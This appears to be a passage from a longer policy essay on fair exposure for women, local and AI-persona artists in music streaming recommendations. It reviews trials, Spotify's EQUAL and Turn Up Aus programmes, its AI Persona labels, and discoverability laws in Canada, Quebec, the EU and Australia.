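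The legality of ranking artists by gender is unclear. Zehlike and colleagues present FA\*IR as a way to take "positive action", measures that help under-represented groups. They mention Spain's rule that at least 40% of political candidates in larger districts must be women, and a US goal that people with disabilities should make up 12% of workers in federal agencies. Governments do sometimes allow or require targets, but these examples concern jobs and elections, and a streaming service doesn't employ the artists it ranks.

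Laws against discrimination can also protect men. The λ rule moves every man down because he is a man, even in a list that is already mostly women. FA\*IR changes the ranking only when the number of women falls below a minimum, which may make it easier to defend as positive action. It also makes harm to individuals easier to trace, since the only people disadvantaged are those ranked below someone with a lower score. A service would need legal advice in each country before using either rule.

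### What live trials measure

Streaming services constantly run trials, but they rarely publish results on fairness. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of remedies tested with retraining, found that 54% of studies measured only performance, such as how often people clicked. Another 29% measured both performance and fairness, and 17% measured only fairness. Live trials and studies from industry were the most likely to use performance measures.

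*Multi-Modal Causal Disentanglement for Multi-Domain Sequential Audio Recommendation* (2026) reports a two-week trial of a new recommendation method on NetEase Cloud Music, a large streaming service, in May 2026. The method raised listening time by 1.0% for songs and 1.6% for podcasts. The published results don't show which artists gained.

Some trials report effects on new music. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) describes a February 2025 test on a service with tens of millions of daily users. The new model used more information about the content of songs, which can help when a song has few plays. Users saved 2.8% more songs overall, and the chance that they saved a track less than 30 days old rose by 6.0%. Listening time for these new tracks rose by 3.1%. These results are encouraging for new releases, but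 they don't show whether unknown artists benefited, because famous artists release new music too. *Let's Get It Started* describes an online test of Deezer's row of new albums that also measured how many different releases users saw, which is closer to what artists care about.

The closest evidence about gender from real listeners is the correlation Epps-Darling and colleagues found on Spotify, but it can't show whether recommendations changed what people chose.

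Experiments on fairness to creators are also harder to run than ordinary tests. If a service promotes a singer to half of its users, her extra plays can affect what the shared model recommends to the other half, which makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Artists may take months to release more music in response to a larger audience. *Creator-Side Recommender System* therefore uses a longer experiment to measure creators' activity.

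People may not notice a moderate change. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe an online study in which 500 people received more recommendations of low-budget, non-blockbuster films. With the right settings, this influenced what participants chose, but they didn't report noticing that the recommendations were fairer unless the system told them. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, similarly found little awareness of gender disparities in recommendations.

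This makes it seem less likely that listeners would leave over a gradual change, as the newcomer fears, though films and music may differ. It also strengthens the objection about paternalism, because people can't refuse a change they don't know about. A service could tell half the participants in a trial about the change and compare how many in each group skip the added songs.

A podcast trial could serve as a model for such a test. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested software that used early signs of lasting interest to choose which recently released shows to recommend. The number of recommendations for recent shows stayed the same, but each one led to more listening over the next 60 days. A music service could keep the number of recommendations for new artists fixed, give female artists a larger share of them for some users, and measure how many of those users were still playing the artists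 two months later.

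## What have streaming services and governments done?

Streaming services have mostly promoted women and local artists through separate playlists and campaigns, and have not changed their general ranking. Canada, Quebec and the European Union have passed laws that affect what these services show people, but none yet requires music services to give any group of artists a set share of recommendations. In August 2026, Spotify decided to stop recommending "AI Personas", which shows that a service can choose to change the exposure of a whole category.

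### Spotify's programme for women

In 2021, Spotify started EQUAL, a programme with its own playlists and section of the app that features selected women as "ambassadors". EQUAL playlists had 29 million streams across 177 markets in the first six months, according to Spotify. Australian artists alone had 7.9 billion streams in Australia that year, so the playlists can hardly have changed women's share of listening worldwide.

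By about early 2024, Spotify had added more than 6,900 women to EQUAL playlists, and these artists had received 1.3 billion editorial streams within their first month in the programme. That averages about 188,000 each, although a few stars could account for most of the total. Most of the streams probably came from Spotify's other editorial playlists, because at the rate of the first six months, EQUAL's own playlists would have needed more than 20 years to produce 1.3 billion streams.

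Neither figure shows how many streams the women gained by joining. Spotify's staff hand-pick the ambassadors, according to Sounds Profitable's *Spotify Marks 5 Years of EQUAL*, and may well choose singers whose careers are already growing. An artist who joins the week she releases a single would have had more streams anyway. Spotify could measure the effect by listing twice as many suitable women as it has room for, choosing half at random, and comparing the two groups' streams a few months later.

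Spotify's other figures have the same problem. Spotify reports that about 59% of the ambassadors' listeners live outside the artist's home country. This could be normal for singers at that level, and checking would require the figure for similar women outside the programme. A company release reposted by That Eric Alper calls EQUAL a "game-changer". It reports that women's share of artists earning at least $1 million a year on Spotify rose from 14% in 2017 to 18% in 2024, but more than half of that period came before EQUAL existed.

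### A playlist for Australian music

Turn Up Aus, which Spotify launched in April 2025, works in a similar way. It includes fan events, training for people in the industry and a hub with an all-Australian playlist. Limelight's *Spotify launches new campaign to boost Australian music* reports that Spotify would not alter its algorithm to prioritise Australian music in Australia. Spotify's local managing director told The Music that the company had planned the campaign for more than a year, based on what artists and others in the industry thought would help.

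Spotify paid 330 million Australian dollars to the country's music rights holders in 2025, and royalties for Australian artists rose 7% that year. Spotify credits this growth to programmes including Turn Up Aus and EQUAL. But royalties include money from listeners abroad, and Australian artists' international streams were already growing before the Turn Up Aus campaign began. According to a Spotify report covered by The Music, those streams grew by 37% between March 2021 and March 2025, which is about 8% a year.

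In Australia, Australian songwriters' share of streams fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in the year to June 2026, the first full year of the Turn Up Aus campaign. It might have fallen further without the campaign. Spotify doesn't seem to have published how many streams the playlist gets or whether its listeners go on to play more Australian music elsewhere.

An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether a service adds a playlist or changes its ranking. Suppose Australian music makes up 8.5% of streams in Australia, both overall and among the 30% of streams that come from the service's own recommendations. If the service raised the Australian share of its recommendations to 12%, and listeners accepted the change, the overall share would rise by about one percentage point. An all-Australian playlist would need a little over 1% of all listening in the country to have the same effect, or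 about 2% if half of its listeners would have chosen Australian songs anyway.

The two methods also reach different people. A playlist of Australian music reaches only those who open it, and Music Australia found that only a third of keen listeners actively look for Australian music. A change to the ranking reaches people who never think about where an artist comes from. It also affects people who don't want more local music, which is a reason for a service to prefer the playlist.

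A separate playlist can still influence the ranking through the listening histories of the people who use it. But it could also help a service claim that local music is easy to find while everyone else's recommendations stay the same.

### AI Personas

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced that it would label artist profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. It said the new "AI Persona" badge was meant to make it "the most transparent and trustworthy place to listen to music", in a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie (2026). The badges were due to appear from mid-September on artist pages, in search results and in playlists, according to TechRepublic's *Spotify to Flag AI ‘Personas’ and Keep Them Out of Recommendations* (2026). By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of algorithmic and editorial recommendations. Since the badge appears in search results, people can presumably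 still find the music by searching.

Artists can disclose an AI identity themselves, but Spotify also reviews profiles and can apply the label without the artist's agreement. It checks whether names, identities or images seem to be made with generative AI, and artists can appeal. Fu (2026), in *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*, writes that Spotify is looking for "photorealistic AI-generated identities", so cartoon bands such as Gorillaz should not be labelled.

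Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) explains that the badge depends on the artist's public identity, not on how the music was made. Artists can describe their use of AI in the music through a separate tool called AI credits. So a songwriter who records real instruments but invents a singer with a realistic face could lose all recommendations, while a real person who uploads a thousand generated songs under their own name could keep them. Deezer's policy instead targets the music, leaving AI-generated tracks out of recommendations. Spotify's rule makes sense if the aim is to stop listeners being deceived about who is singing, but Deezer's is better suited to protecting human musicians from competition with generated music.

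Mistakes could hurt little-known artists. Suppose Spotify reviewed a million profiles, of which 20,000 were AI personas. If its method caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the human artists, it would label 19,000 AI personas and 9,800 human artists, so about a third of the labels would be wrong. A famous singer can point to concerts and interviews in an appeal, but someone with one song and a heavily edited photograph has less evidence. Some artists also have good reasons to hide their faces. A gay singer in a country where being openly gay is dangerous might use an AI-generated portrait for privacy and lose recommendations because of it. Spotify doesn't appear to have published error rates or the number of successful appeals.

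Spotify's rule on AI personas weakens any argument that a service can't adjust recommendations by category. Spotify has chosen not to make an adjustment for Australian music. Promoting that music would require a target for how much exposure it should get and would push down other human artists, whereas leaving a category out requires no target. These practical differences are matters of policy rather than limits on what the software can do.

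### The main laws

The table compares the best-known rules. "Prominence" means a good position on screen, such as a place on the home page.

| Measure | What it uses | Who is covered | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Funding and prominence | Audio and video streaming services | In force, but the government is dropping the payments and the regulator has set no exposure targets |
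| Quebec's Bill 109 | Prominence and possible quotas for French | Audio and video platforms, makers of smart TVs | Passed in December 2025, with the details left to regulations |
| EU Digital Services Act | Disclosure, user choice and risk assessment | Platforms that publish material from users | In force |
| EU audiovisual media rules | A 30% catalogue quota and prominence for European works | On-demand video services | In force |
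| UNESCO convention on cultural diversity | Recognition of countries' right to support their own culture | Governments | In force since 2007 |
| Australian parliamentary recommendation | A higher local share in automated playlists | Music streaming services | Not law |

A service can meet a quota for its catalogue without recommending the works the quota covers. For example, a music service with 100 million tracks could meet a 10% quota for French songs by carrying ten million of them, yet recommend almost none. The EU's video rules therefore require prominence for European works as well as a catalogue quota, but they don't apply to music services.

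### Canada's dispute over payments

Canada's Online Streaming Act came into force in April 2023 and gave the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, two main ways to support Canadian work online. It can make streaming services pay into cultural funds, and it can set conditions on how they present Canadian programmes and music. The law doesn't allow the CRTC to require a particular algorithm, so it has to regulate the results that algorithms produce.

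In 2024, the CRTC ordered the larger foreign services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue. Spotify, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and others challenged the order, and a court suspended the payments that December. The regulator later raised the contribution to 15%. The government responded on 3 June 2026 by promising 600 million Canadian dollars of public money and a review of the decision. Fasken's *The federal government announces review of the online streaming* (2026) reports that the government was worried about higher costs for broadcasters and online services, and wanted Canadian culture to stay affordable.

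In a letter to the court on 17 July, government lawyers wrote that the government also intended to eliminate the original 5% contribution and replace it with public funding (Geist, 2026, *Starting Over*). Michael Geist, a law professor and long-standing critic of the streaming law, thinks a new system of payments is years away. Before the CRTC can start again, the government has to publish a draft instruction, consult on it for at least 30 days and put it before both houses of Parliament.

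Cultural organisations then learned that they would get no new money from the big American services, according to The Wire Report's *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* (2026). In September, Legree's *‘Nothing further to report’* (2026) reported that the government had kept to its plan even after trade talks with the United States ended. In early November, the culture minister, Marc Miller, insisted that streaming companies would eventually pay their fair share but wouldn't say when (Van Dyk, *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*, 2026).

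According to *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (Geist, 2026), the public money largely follows the plan the CRTC had made for the streamers' contributions, at more than double the cost. The money covers one year, to March 2027. By 10 November the government still hadn't issued its instruction to the CRTC.

These funds may help musicians and film-makers produce more work, but they don't change where a streaming service places that work. A singer could record an album with a grant and still face the cold-start problem.

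### Visibility in Canada

The rules on visibility have survived so far. On 21 May 2026, the CRTC (2026) set out a framework for discoverability. It considers work discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for it, so a good search function isn't enough. The regulator also wants services to put Canadian and Indigenous work in general playlists and recommendations, not only in "Canada-specific silos". A service that offered only a separate hub like Turn Up Aus would therefore fall short.

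The framework has no numerical targets. The CRTC thought they would be premature because services measure visibility differently and don't all use the official definition of Canadian content, so a playlist of "Canadian" songs may include some that don't meet it. Instead, the CRTC plans to agree on separate commitments with each service. Services would first measure how visible Canadian work already is, then report on their progress. The CRTC expects its first general review after three years of reporting. A separate consultation may lead to additional rules for music.

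The CRTC suggests measuring how much Canadian work is in the catalogue, how often it appears on people's screens, how often they click on it and how much of it they watch or listen to. Comparing these figures would show whether Canadian music is seen less or chosen less. If it makes up 10% of the suitable catalogue but only 6% of appearances on screen and 6% of plays, people choose it as often as other music when they see it, so the problem is its low visibility. If it makes up 10% of appearances but only 6% of plays, people see it but choose it less often than other music.

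Measuring only how often songs are shown would be risky. A service could show Canadian songs twice as often by recommending them to listeners who are unlikely to want them. If the share of showings that led to a click then fell by half, the service could report success even though the musicians got no extra plays. YouTube Music's test with new releases showed how easily this can happen.

At the regulator's hearings, foreign streaming services generally argued that they already help people find Canadian work. They opposed detailed rules and wanted any requirements tailored to each service. Apple, Amazon and Google said that obligations to supply data about works could be burdensome, although Amazon was willing to help develop common standards. The Directors Guild of Canada wanted services to report how they use recommendations and promotion. Most groups that favoured stronger rules represented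 creators or broadcasters. Audiences had fewer advocates, but the Ontario Library Association pointed out that data on works often lacked information about language and Indigenous content.

Even the first step, identifying Canadian songs, is unfinished. In October, the CRTC (2026) launched a free database that combines information from several industry sources, mainly to help radio stations meet their content requirements. It began with a large selection of popular songs, and the regulator plans to add more French, Indigenous and other-language music. Until then, a service that relied on the database would probably measure exposure better for Canadian stars than for the musicians who most need help.

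Visibility has also become a trade issue. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the United States had pressed Canada to change its position on discoverability, and that American demands would have affected Canada's ability to protect its culture, including the French language. The disagreement helped end the trade talks. *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the regulator decided to proceed with the rules anyway. Unifor (2026), a union that represents media workers, welcomed the decision but wanted the government to bring back the payments.

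Stephens, in *How Did Content Discoverability Become a Third-Rail Issue for Canada-US Trade Talks?*, notes that American objections used to focus on the payments and now seem to focus more on promotion. The shift is understandable, because a fee costs a company money, while a rule on prominence affects how its main product works. Stephens isn't convinced that the argument over payments has gone away.

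### French songs in Quebec

Quebec's law goes further than Canada's because it lets the province set quotas, through regulations, for how much French-language work a platform must provide. BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025) reports that the government has 18 months to do so, which would be until about June 2027. The law also amends Quebec's charter of human rights to include a right to discover and access French-language culture.

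The same article gives two of the government's reasons. Only 8.5% of the 10,000 most-streamed songs in Quebec in 2023 were in French, and the culture minister said that 92% of young people had difficulty finding French-language work on platforms. The first figure counts songs, not streams, and doesn't show how much of the result is due to people's tastes and how much to what services recommend. As in the Australian surveys, the second figure depends on whether people take "finding" to mean searching for a name or coming across something new.

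Quebec's Bill 109 applies to music and video platforms and to makers of connected devices such as smart TVs. Platforms that meet criteria to be set by regulation will have to register, according to Blakes' *Bill 109 Passes*. The date the law takes effect was also undecided ten days after the vote, when Cassels' *Quebec Passes Bill 109 to Regulate the Discoverability of French-Language Audio* (2025) appeared.

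A quota could apply to a service's catalogue or to its recommendations. The big services might meet a catalogue quota without changing anything, since they already carry a great deal of music from France. For a recommendation quota, regulators would have to decide whether to count songs, exposure or plays, and whether each listener's recommendations had to meet it. If the quota applied only to the service as a whole, the service could meet it by recommending much more French music to people who already play it and none to anyone else.

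Osler's *Quebec introduces Bill 109 on discoverability of French-language content on digital platforms* describes the law's purpose as promoting original French-language work. Unless the regulations add a rule about where work comes from, a service could count rap from Paris toward a quota, but not songs in Inuktitut by an Inuk singer from northern Quebec.

The technology industry objects mainly on trade grounds. CCIA, an American trade association, estimates in *Trade Implications of Quebec’s Cultural Sovereignty Streaming Act (Bill 109)* (2025) that about 80% of the services covered are based in the United States. It also objects that the province could dictate how platforms recommend French-language work. American companies would bear most of the cost, but the 80% figure doesn't show that the law singles them out, because they run most of the large services.

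A more immediate problem is that Quebec may not have the power to set these quotas. Mondaq's *Bill 109 Passes* explains that Canadian courts have treated broadcasting as a federal matter, while Quebec claims authority over culture and language in the province. A court challenge could delay or remove the quotas. Services might also have to measure Canadian work and French-language work separately.

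### Disclosure and choice in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommendations without favouring any country's culture. It requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any ways users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling (using a person's data to infer things such as their interests).

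The law applies to all but the smallest companies that publish material on behalf of their users. It clearly covers YouTube, TikTok and Amazon's online shop, where other companies sell books. Netflix licenses or produces its films itself, so its film recommendations fall outside these rules. Spotify is a mixed case, because record companies supply most of its music under licence, while users create public playlists and many podcasts.

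It is fairly easy to check whether a platform has published an explanation or added a switch, but harder to tell whether either one helps creators. For example, a platform may accurately say that recommendations depend on "your activity and the popularity of the video" without disclosing how often its software recommends women.

Turning off profiling could make some imbalances worse. If a music service replaced personal recommendations with the most popular songs, local music would probably lose exposure, as it did in the long simulation, though women might gain some. A service could reduce this loss by recommending the songs most popular in the listener's country.

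The duties on risk are more relevant to bias. The largest platforms must assess each year whether their systems harm fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and reduce the risks they find. Independent auditors check their compliance. Approved researchers can request internal data to study these risks. They could ask YouTube, for instance, for the figures needed for the comparison of Black and white musicians suggested earlier.

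### UNESCO and Australia

UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity gives governments some support for rules like Canada's. It recognises that cultural works are more than ordinary goods and that countries may take measures to protect and promote them. Under the convention, governments should also pay attention to the needs of women, minorities and Indigenous peoples. But it sets no quotas for streaming services, and members account for their policies mainly by reporting on them every four years. The United States hasn't joined, so the convention gives Canada little help in a trade dispute between the two countries.

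In March 2025, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government work with music services to increase the proportion of Australian music in their algorithmic or automated playlists. It said the government should strongly consider a law to make the services do this if they didn't cooperate (Parliament of Australia's *Am I Ever Gonna See You Live Again?* (2025)). APRA AMCOS welcomed the recommendation.

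The Australian Government (2025) replied in November that it "notes" the proposal, without agreeing to it or rejecting it. The reply mentions marketing campaigns and talks with the industry through Music Australia, but no target, deadline or commitment to a law. Spotify had argued that most Australians already found local music easily. *Spotify Wrapped ghosted NZ music again. Local artists and audiences deserve more*, an opinion article from Massey University in New Zealand, argues the opposite on behalf of listeners as well as musicians, citing the falling share of local streams in Australia and New Zealand.

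A future Australian law would have to define "Australian song" and "automated playlist". If it covered only named playlists, a service could meet the target there and leave its autoplay and radio features unchanged. The government would also need to know what share of recommendations is currently Australian, a figure that services have not published. It could ask them for that figure now, without setting a quota.

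### Rules on gender and race

Most of these measures concern language or nationality. For decades, radio stations have had to play set amounts of local music, so regulators have definitions and lists to start from. Official records of artists' gender or race are much rarer, and many people would object to a government keeping them.

Canada's framework comes closest to a wider approach because it includes Indigenous work, and services are expected to help people find work that reflects the country's regional and cultural diversity. Its suggested measurements cover French and Indigenous languages but not artists' gender or race. In the EU, the rules on discrimination could cover gender and race, but they set no targets for any group.

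The main measures for women in music are still voluntary programmes such as EQUAL, which a company can shrink or close at any time. Rules for local music wouldn't necessarily help women. A service could meet a target for Canadian music largely with Drake and The Weeknd, without giving Canadian women any more exposure.
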